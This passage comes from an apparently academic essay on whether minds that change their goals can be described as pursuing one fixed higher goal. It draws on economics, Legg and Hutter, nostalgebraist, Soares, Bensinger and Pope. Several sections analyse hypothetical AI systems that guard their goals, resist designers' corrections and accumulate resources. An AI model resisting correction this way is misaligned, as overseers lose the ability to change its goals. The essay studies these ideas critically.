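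To see how this might apply to Ruth, suppose an hour of chess always gives her 3 units of enjoyment, while an hour at the piano gives her 1 unit for the first two years and 4 units after that. These numbers are invented. She wants enjoyment as much as ever, but the piano gives her 2 units less per hour than chess for two years, and 1 unit more after that. If she plays the same number of hours every year and cares equally about early and late years, switching from chess to piano gives her more enjoyment overall only if she plays for more than six years in all.

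Put this way, the account predicts that people will take up difficult music when they are young, and that a woman of ninety will stay with chess. It also predicts that a pianist whose injury stops her playing will go back to chess, which still gives her 3 units an hour. If Ruth instead found that chess now bored her, the account would imply that her chess capital had run down, and one could check whether she had lost any of her skill.

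Other parts of the theory can fit different outcomes more easily. As a listener's skill grows, she needs less time to produce the same appreciation, so she may listen for more hours or fewer. Stigler and Becker say that she will listen for more if her demand for appreciation responds strongly to its falling cost. In harmful addictions, the cost rises instead, because each dose of heroin reduces the user's capacity for euphoria. The user takes more heroin over time if demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its cost. The theory can therefore fit rising or falling use in either case, depending on how strongly demand responds to cost. Unless someone can measure the demand for euphoria separately, they have to infer it from the drug use it is supposed to explain.

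The editor who handled the article wrote to Becker with a similar complaint, that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to produce any hypotheses that one could refute even in principle. An article in Mises Daily, a free-market publication, objects that Stigler and Becker define tastes so that they cannot change. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year, they will say that his consumption capital has changed, while the constant tastes behind it are never visible. The Mises Daily article adds that if all tastes stand in a constant relation to one another, one could reduce them to a taste for a single hypothetical good and give that good any name.

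Becker extended the theory in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), which distinguishes personal capital, which comes from a person's own past, from social capital, which comes from the influence of others. The economist David Throsby praised the book for producing many testable propositions. One such proposition, from the theory of rational addiction that Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, is that smokers who learn that cigarettes will cost more next year should smoke less this year, because smoking now makes it harder to go without later. A person whose tastes merely drifted would have no reason to do this. Becker and others found this pattern in cigarette sales. But in 2004 the economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard statistical test to milk, eggs and oranges, and found that these counted as addictive too. The prediction is therefore informative, but passing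 this test does not confirm it.

The theory explains something whenever economists can measure the capital independently of the behaviour, by testing a listener's ear or counting hours of practice. Its boldest claim, that tastes are alike, could then be shown to be false. Two sisters with the same lessons, the same ear and the same income should want about the same amount of music. If they do not, and an economist replies that they must differ in some capital that nobody has noticed, the theory no longer predicts how much music they will want. Ruth's constant taste for enjoyment adds little to the theory's predictions, which come from its claims about how skill grows and how long it lasts.

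### One goal for everything

Some writers go further and attribute the same goal to every agent. Jamie Freestone, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only self-perpetuation deserves to be called a goal. Bostrom treats survival as a means to almost any final goal. Freestone reverses this and claims that a paperclip maximizer must put its own survival first, or it will not last long enough to make paperclips. He says that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, which he admits is tautological but thinks is hard to deny.

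The tautology is true, but it does not follow that self-perpetuation is anyone's goal. Ruth needs oxygen to play the piano, but she does not play in order to breathe. Freestone himself lists predators that eat too much of their prey and parasites that kill their hosts too fast, and he notes that almost every species has died out. If we treat survival as evidence that agents pursue it, and extinction as evidence only that some pursue it badly, nothing an organism does could count against the claim.

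His best example is the bacterium *Aliivibrio fischeri*, which lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where its light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling substance and lights up when there is enough of it around, which happens when many bacteria are packed together. This is the waterworks rule again, dark before the signal and lit after it. The bacteria also glow in a crowded laboratory flask, with no squid to hide. The rule predicts this, but a goal of hiding the squid would not. The explanation belongs with natural selection, which accounts for why bacteria with this rule are common. That is a claim about populations, and it could turn out to be false.

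Freestone does make one claim about individual systems that evidence could refute. He doubts that an AI can actively pursue any particular task until it is competent at preserving itself. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied fetched a key to reach its goal square but had no means of preserving itself. Freestone could reply that the model was not really pursuing anything, but he would then have to say what else a system must do to count as pursuing a task.

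## Whether the distinction between structure and behaviour saves the critique

A critic of the goal-plus-optimizer model could examine proposed higher goals one at a time and ask of each whether it predicts anything. The distinction between structural and behavioural goals seems to offer a quicker way, because it would dispose of all of them at once:

1. The critique denies that a general intelligence must have a fixed final goal as a part of its mechanism, which is a structural goal.
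2. The redescription objection supplies only a behavioural goal, a description that fits what the mind does.
3. A mind can have a behavioural goal without a matching structural one.
4. So the objection does not contradict the critique.

Premise 3 is true, as the delivery robot with its table of moves showed. The other two premises are less secure.

### What the critics deny

Premise 1 fits part of what nostalgebraist attacks, since the wrapper is a model of a mechanism. If a defender answers with a utility function over Ruth's histories, nostalgebraist can reply that no part of Ruth computes that function or uses it to choose between chess and the piano.

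But nostalgebraist allows that the AI may only behave as though it had the loop. A defender who believes only this makes no claim about mechanisms, so premise 1 does not contradict their view.

The caveat helps the redescription objection less than it may seem to, because it is hard to behave as though one had a wrapper. An agent with a wrapper would try to stop its goal from changing. Suppose someone had told Ruth at twenty-two that a certain recital would end her interest in chess. She might have gone anyway, out of curiosity, whereas an agent with a wrapper around chess would have stayed at home. People often permit or welcome changes in their goals, as nostalgebraist observes, and this is evidence about behaviour. So the critique is that such people neither have a wrapper nor behave as though they had one. The function over Ruth's histories does not show otherwise, since some such function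 would fit her whether she went to the recital or stayed at home.

Premise 1 fits Weinbaum and Veitas's criticism of Legg and Hutter even less well. Weinbaum and Veitas claim their definition of intelligence works only if the agent has a clearly defined goal that assigns values to states of the world and of the agent. Legg and Hutter require less, since they treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever those are.

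One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that an agent can be scored against a goal it does not contain. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. On turn *k* it can rest, which earns 2^(−*k*−4), or climb, which earns nothing but lets it slide down on the next turn. Sliding on turn *k* earns 2^(−*k*). An agent that compares only immediate rewards will rest forever and collect 1/16 in total. One that looks two turns ahead will alternate between climbing and sliding and collect about 1/3. Legg and Hutter score both agents by total reward, although nothing in the short-sighted agent aims at total reward. A critic who says that an intelligent agent need not contain the goal it is scored against therefore agrees with them. Weinbaum and Veitas's real complaint is that the score leaves out how an agent comes to have problems to solve, and that complaint does not depend on whether the goal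 is inside the agent.

Some of the people most worried about AI also accept the structural claim in premise 1. Nate Soares has long argued that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. Readers took him to mean that any practical AI will be cleanly organized around a single objective, but he has said he does not claim this. He expects the first AI minds to be a mess, with no separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. What such a mind ends up doing will depend on how it resolves its internal tensions.

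Soares expects that if an AI can force the future into some narrow range of outcomes, one can reasonably describe it as pursuing an objective, more or less and most of the time, even while it is still a mess. He also expects a fully superintelligent AI to be oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, and guesses that its mechanism will be clean too. The distinction between structure and behaviour does not affect the first belief, which concerns only behaviour. It bears on the second only if the critic also has reason to think that the mess will last.

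The absence of a wrapper suggests to nostalgebraist that people might reason with an AI and change its mind. Soares instead concludes that designers will have no place to put the goal they want, and that by the time the AI has made such a place for itself, it will not let them change it.

### What the objection supplies

Premise 2 is true of the history-based construction, which starts from a policy and uses no information about how the agent produces that policy. It is false of the household robot that chooses activities based on its record of learning progress, and of the paperclip maximizer with a safeguard, because both have structural meta-goals. The redescription objection succeeds for these two agents because the goal-plus-optimizer model fits them once the higher goal replaces the changing goals.

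The rescue therefore cannot work for every mind at once, and a critic cannot assume that Ruth is unlike the robot with the record. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which an observer could, in principle, identify an agent's goal by watching it. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to put the agent into environments designed for the purpose. The agent must maximize its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in every new environment. These conditions do not hold for people, and Arghal and colleagues think they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

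Looking inside the agent raises a different difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws on a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and others, who found brain activity that tracks a mouse's progress through a task. The same activity serves several possible outcomes, so a mouse can reach a goal by representing its progress without representing the goal. If Ruth's brain works like this, the same cells might track her progress through an endgame and through a sonata, with no part of her brain representing a goal that covers both. This would support nostalgebraist's picture of abilities that serve one purpose after another.

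But the same paper gives the defender a reply to this rescue, because it argues that goals need not lie wholly inside an agent. A therapist may tell a client that she is really searching for recognition. If the therapist can be right although nothing in the client's brain stands for recognition, then Ruth might also have had one lifelong goal that no part of her brain encodes, and the absence of a structural goal would not show that she lacked one. The defender would still have to explain what makes the therapist right. Presumably it is that the client will stop searching if she gets recognition but not if she gets money or company instead, which is a prediction that could fail.

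### When the structural difference makes no visible difference

In the discussion of Soares's statement, a commenter describes an AI that has been making as much water as it can and then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or the heavier kind, deuterium. Different parts of the AI might favour different kinds, so that it keeps undoing its own work. It might also switch entirely to heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light water.

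If the AI switches to heavy water, one could say that it has changed its goal, or that it has kept its goal and changed its opinion about what "water" referred to. The commenter suspects that the choice is arbitrary, because an observer may be unable to tell whether the AI's probabilities or its utilities have changed. If so, the structural difference that the critic insists on cannot be observed and has no consequences.

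A small calculation shows when this is right. Suppose one AI is 90% sure that its designers meant heavy water and 10% sure that they meant light. Another is sure that it should care about both, in a ratio of nine to one. Let the value of either kind of water grow with the logarithm of the share of resources spent on it. If *x* is the share that goes to heavy water, both AIs maximize

0.9 · ln *x* + 0.1 · ln(1 − *x*)

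and both choose *x* = 0.9, for a score of −0.33. Now let someone offer them a test that reveals what the designers meant. The uncertain AI could then spend everything on the right kind, which would raise its score to 0, so it will pay for the test. The other AI has nothing to learn from it and will pay nothing. In reply to the commenter, another participant added that an uncertain AI may also avoid actions it cannot undo, in case it later finds out that they were bad by the correct goal.

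So the two descriptions are interchangeable only when the AI has nothing left to find out. Anyone who wants to correct an AI's goal needs it to care about finding out. A record of how much water of each kind it makes would not show whether it cares.

### Guarding goals and seeking resources

Defenders of the goal-plus-optimizer model usually want it because it predicts that a powerful agent will guard its goals and gather resources. Whether these predictions still hold after redescription depends on what stays fixed in the new description.

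| What stays fixed | What the agent guards | Whether it gathers resources |
|---|---|---|
| A function fitted to the agent's policy | Whatever its policy makes it guard, if anything | Only if its policy already includes doing so |
| A structural meta-goal, such as learning | The meta-goal, but no particular goal under it | Yes, if they help with the meta-goal |
| Only a goal-update rule, and the agent foresees its changes of goal | Its present goal, if it cares what happens after the change | Only if it expects to keep its goal for long enough |
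| Only a goal-update rule, and the agent does not foresee its changes of goal | Nothing, against changes it does not expect | Yes, for its present goal |

The second row preserves Bostrom's conclusion about guarding goals but moves it up a level. If Ruth's lasting goal is to keep learning, she will give up chess without a struggle, but she should refuse a drug that would make her content to play the same five pieces for the rest of her life. People could argue an AI of this kind out of any particular project by showing it a better one, but they could not expect to argue it out of its standard for what counts as better. A defender who establishes such a meta-goal has therefore shown something worth worrying about, although the AI would look much more flexible than a paperclip maximizer.

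An agent can have a reason to gather resources, however, without any higher goal. Yudkowsky's example is someone who makes a chess move to win a game, then a tournament, then prize money, and spends the money on renting a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. nostalgebraist quotes this with approval and claims to reason the same way, but denies that such reasoning requires an outermost loop with one goal aimed at the whole world. The prize money would be useful for other goals too, such as buying sheet music. This is why TekhneMakre expects minds that shift from goal to goal to pursue most of the same means as minds that don't.

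TekhneMakre's expectation needs a qualification that depends on how fast the goals shift. Suppose an agent can spend its money on its present goal today, or invest it for a month and have 10% more. It cares only about its present goal, and there is a probability *p* that another goal will replace this one during the month, in which case the money will do nothing for the goal it has now. Each unit it invests is worth

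1.1 · (1 − *p*)

to its present goal. If *p* is 5%, this comes to 1.045, and the agent invests. If *p* is 20%, it comes to 0.88, and the agent spends the money at once. The two are equal when *p* is one eleventh, or about 9%. An agent that doesn't see the change coming will invest in either case, and so will one that wants to do well by whatever goal it has next month.

So an agent that changes its goals often, knows it, and cares only about its present goal may accumulate few resources. But most people change their deepest goals over decades, which makes *p* very small. An AI that changed its goals that slowly would have nearly as much reason to gather money, knowledge and influence as one that never changed them. Distinguishing structure from behaviour does not remove this worry, which never depended on the redescription objection.

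### Three answers to nostalgebraist

Bensinger, TekhneMakre and Pope all answered nostalgebraist's question without redescribing minds that revise their goals as optimizers of a fixed higher goal. TekhneMakre thinks theorists discuss fixed goals partly because they are simpler, and partly to block the reply that a smarter mind would see that its goal was silly, since one can show formally that a mind could be arbitrarily capable and still have that goal. A fixed-goal agent used in this way is an example of a possible mind, and humans who revise their goals are not a counterexample to the claim that such a mind is possible.

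TekhneMakre's other reason concerns minds that might rewrite themselves. A mind is *reflectively stable* if, after considering how it makes decisions, it would keep deciding that way. An analysis of how an unstable mind works today may not apply tomorrow. TekhneMakre emphasizes that nobody has proved that a mind must optimize a goal function to be stable, and hopes that it need not. One possible counterexample is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, which can at least endorse its own way of choosing.

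Bensinger predicts that goals will stabilize. He argues that each stage of a single mind has its own goal, and would best achieve that goal if it stayed in force from then on. The stages agree that one goal should win, though not on which one. He therefore compares a mind with unstable goals to a group of agents living at the same time and fighting over the same resources. Either the strongest takes control or they merge into one agent with a compromise goal, as the woman and the werewolf might.

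This is persuasive for a mind whose stages each want to govern the whole future, which is how the protective agent thinks about its project. It is less persuasive when the stages do not want that. In the original question, nostalgebraist had already noted that the literature on whether an AI would make its preferences consistent assumes they are fixed in time. nostalgebraist also granted that an agent with a wrapper would resist changes to its goal, but pointed out that this does not explain where the wrapper comes from. Similarly, if each of Alice's stages is a small mind with its own wrapper, it is not surprising that they end up building a large one.

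The child who loved spaceships, an example from nostalgebraist's follow-up essay, is a good reply to the werewolf example. Two stages of a mind fight only if their goals conflict and at least one stage minds losing. The woman and the wolf have something to fight about because the wolf comes back every month and undoes what she has done. The eight-year-old never comes back, and the thirty-year-old physicist is doing what the child's interest grew into, which doesn't spoil the child's plans.

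Bensinger could answer that people put up with changes in their goals because they have no choice. Nobody offered Ruth a pill that would have kept her in love with chess. Sufficiently capable agents will have such options, and some of their stages will use them. People do take vows to bind their later selves, which is some evidence for this. But most people do not try to hold on to the interests they have at twenty, even by easy means such as avoiding new company, which is evidence against it.

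Another participant in the discussion doubts the forecast because the same reasoning implies that humans should have become strategic about everything they do, and they have not. This participant also argues that training data have mattered enormously to what every AI system so far has learned, and so expects any pull towards a single fixed goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards the goals that people specify. This is a fair reason to distrust arguments that predict an AI's goals without considering how its designers trained it. It is weaker as a prediction about systems that can modify themselves, because their later form would depend less on the original training.

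Pope denies that a mind has one definite goal at any given time, an assumption that Bensinger and nostalgebraist both leave unchallenged. He thinks learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible values, and that which of them are active depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new ones. Ruth may be merciless at chess and patient with a child at the piano. Asking which of these is her real value would be a mistake, like asking which height in a population is the true one. It also follows that an AI's values can overlap with a person's to varying degrees, so a small mismatch need not be disastrous.

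Pope concedes a good deal on redescription, though. He expects conflicting values to bargain with one another, and he thinks that if they are intelligent enough, they should agree on a policy that makes the whole system act as though it had a single utility function. He and Bensinger then disagree mainly about how soon and by what route a mind gets there. A mind that had struck such a bargain would have a behavioural goal in an informative sense, because it would no longer spend resources undoing its own work. But the goal would describe the mind only from the bargain onwards. The compromise would be an outcome of the earlier conflict, which is no reason to say that the mind had been pursuing it all along.

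Pope also doubts nostalgebraist's hope that people could persuade an AGI much cleverer than they are by talking to it. He does agree that AGIs trained in complex environments will be morally uncertain by default, as people are.

### A universal goal and a primal value

A defender could give up on finding a particular lifelong goal for Ruth and propose instead that she has always wanted to achieve goals, whatever they might be. Weinbaum and Veitas foresaw this move and called such a goal absurd because its parts conflict.

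One can make their point exact. For every utility function *U* there is an opposite function −*U*, which ranks all histories the other way round. If a universal goal gives both the same weight, they cancel, since

*U*(*h*) + (−*U*(*h*)) = 0

for every history *h*. A goal made up of all such pairs gives every history the value 0, and every policy is equally good at achieving it. The universal goal then turns out to be the same kind of function as the one that gives every history the number 5, and it is just as empty.

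The absurdity disappears if the goals have unequal weights or if the agent can find out which goal applies. Legg and Hutter's measure meets both conditions. It adds up an agent's success over all the environments they admit, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Suppose there are just two environments. In the first, "up" earns ½ on the first turn, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on, while "down" earns nothing. In the second, the rewards for "up" and "down" are swapped. The last two columns give each agent's average score, first with equal weights and then with the first environment counting twice as much because its program is one bit shorter.

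| Agent | Score where "up" pays | Score where "down" pays | Average, equal weights | Average, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes up | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Starts with up, switches if unpaid | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Starts with down, switches if unpaid | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A universal goal need not be absurd even though the two environments reward opposite actions. An agent can learn from its first reward which environment it is in, so some agents do better than others overall. If the environments have unequal weights, there is also a best first move.

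Weinbaum and Veitas can answer that such weights already amount to a point of view, as they think any goal does. The weights also depend on the programming language, and changing the language may reverse which of two short programs is shorter. The weighted universal goal is therefore one goal among many, and the defender would need evidence that Ruth has it. She has shown no interest in doing well across all computable environments.

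Survival might be a better candidate. *Enactivism*, an approach in cognitive science, regards thinking as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, through which things come to matter to it. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo agree with Weinbaum and Veitas that nobody gives an organism its specific values. But they hold that an organism makes sense of events by evaluating how they affect the conservation of its identity. Weinbaum and Veitas object that conserving identity is still a value present from the start, and that any such value limits the agent, because an agent that has achieved it has nothing left to explore.

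Their alternative is that values can come out of a process that did not contain them. Their example is a marketplace in which several vendors sell the same thing. At first buyers and sellers agree on different prices in different places, but as word spreads the differences shrink, and the market settles on a price that nobody had aimed for. This shows that a stable value can arise without anyone aiming at it, but not that values can arise where there were none, since every buyer already wanted to pay less and every seller already wanted to be paid more.

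Bostrom could accept Weinbaum and Veitas's claim that once a value becomes stable, the individual regulates it and resists changes to it. Weinbaum and Veitas think an individual's identity consists in keeping a set of such variables within certain ranges. On their account, a fully stable individual guards its values, but unlike Bensinger, they think few individuals ever become fully stable. They argue that most have *fluid identities*, which change little from one moment to the next but may eventually become radically different.

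### Before there is an agent

The most radical part of their defence concerns *individuation*, an idea they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process in which an individual and its surroundings take shape together through interactions among things that did not yet form that individual. In their view this process rarely ends, so what we call an individual is a relatively stable phase of it.

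Suppose four musicians who barely know each other start meeting on Thursdays. They argue about tempo and about whether to play Haydn or Bartók. A year later they are a quartet with a repertoire, a sound, and an ambition to record all of Bartók's quartets. On the first Thursday there was no quartet to observe or act, so there was no history of its observations and actions and no policy for a utility function to fit. The formal version of the redescription objection starts from an agent's policy, so it cannot be applied to that first meeting. The rational version fails too, because the quartet could not have adopted its ambition on the basis of something it already wanted.

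A defender can look for the higher goal in the four players, each of whom no doubt wanted something, but four people's goals are not one goal of the quartet's. This is a better reply than an appeal to unpredictability. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that nobody could have deduced the outcome from what the players were like beforehand, or predicted it from similar cases, because the players changed each other as they went along. That may be true, but unpredictability alone does not rule out a goal. Two people looking for the best restaurant in a strange town may end up somewhere neither could have predicted.

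The defender might instead say, once the quartet has formed, that the players had been solving the problem of how to become this quartet. Weinbaum and Veitas come close to saying this. They describe every individual as the solution to a problem that had no definite form at the start and that one can only infer from the solution. They add that this does not depart radically from the idea that intelligence is a capacity to solve problems. But if one infers the problem from the solution, any outcome counts as the solution to some problem. If the four had quarrelled and gone home, one could say that they had solved the problem of how to separate. As an explanation, this has the same fault as the history-based construction.

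Even if the argument from individuation succeeds, it is about how an agent gets its first goals. Ruth already had a body, a memory and a policy before the recital, and the dispute about her is over how an existing agent changes its goals. To apply the argument to her, Weinbaum and Veitas would have to say that Ruth at thirty is so different from Ruth at twenty-two that they are not a single agent who could have a lifelong goal. That seems too strong for Ruth. It is more plausible for a quartet that replaces its players one at a time over forty years and takes up a new repertoire with each new player.

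### Whether the measure of coordination is a fixed goal

Weinbaum and Veitas want to be able to say that some of these processes show more intelligence than others, so they propose a measure, and a measure may bring back the fixed quantity that they set out to avoid. For a population *P* at time *t* it is

Int(*P*) = F(*I*(*P*), *OC*(*P*))

where *I* is *integration* and *OC* is *operational complexity*. Integration is the sum of the members' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole, so it is high when each member's state says a lot about the others'. To get operational complexity, one splits the population in two in every possible way, works out how much each half reveals about the other, averages the results for splits of the same size and adds up the averages.

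Suppose each of the four musicians plays every bar either loud or soft, and each is loud half the time. The formulas then give these values, in bits:

| How they play | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, matching within each pair only | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always match | 3 | 2 |

In the body of their paper, Weinbaum and Veitas say that members who act independently have the highest operational complexity. By the formula in their appendix, such a group has none, as the first row shows, because one half of it gives no information about the other. The formula suits their purpose better, because they want both a crowd of strangers and a group in perfect unison to count as less intelligent than a group whose members coordinate and remain distinct, and the formula gives the two pairs the highest operational complexity.

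The formula stays the same while the values, members and boundaries of the group all change. A defender could therefore say that every process of individuation has coordination as its fixed higher goal. That would explain nothing unless something in the process favoured arrangements with higher scores. Weinbaum and Veitas leave F unspecified, so the formulas do not yet determine whether the two pairs score higher than the unison. They also expect the measure to vary over time and say it does not necessarily reach its maximum in relatively stable individuals. If the process were maximizing the measure, one would expect it to settle where the measure was highest.

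The mechanisms Weinbaum and Veitas describe do not compare scores either. In one, interactions that go well become more frequent. In a room full of people who speak different languages, for example, those who share a language soon talk mostly to each other. In the other, agents adjust their behaviour to one another until it fits. Four musicians who did this might end up as two pairs that never listen to each other, or go on from there to playing in unison, and neither mechanism would stop them where the score was highest. These mechanisms form a goal-update rule. An observer can use the measure to judge the results, but it becomes a meta-goal only if somebody builds a system that computes it and acts to raise it. Weinbaum and Veitas are interested in whether people could guide such processes towards practical uses, and a designer who did so by maximizing the measure would have built an agent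 that fits the goal-plus-optimizer model.

They admit one tendency that seems to run through everything they describe. Repeated patterns of interaction tend to become habits, and they take this as a sign of a bias towards order, though a temporary and local one that is itself a product of individuation. A defender of the redescription may see in this bias the fixed goal they wanted to do without. But repeating patterns last longer than others, so there are more of them to find, and this is also true of ripples in sand, which have no goals.
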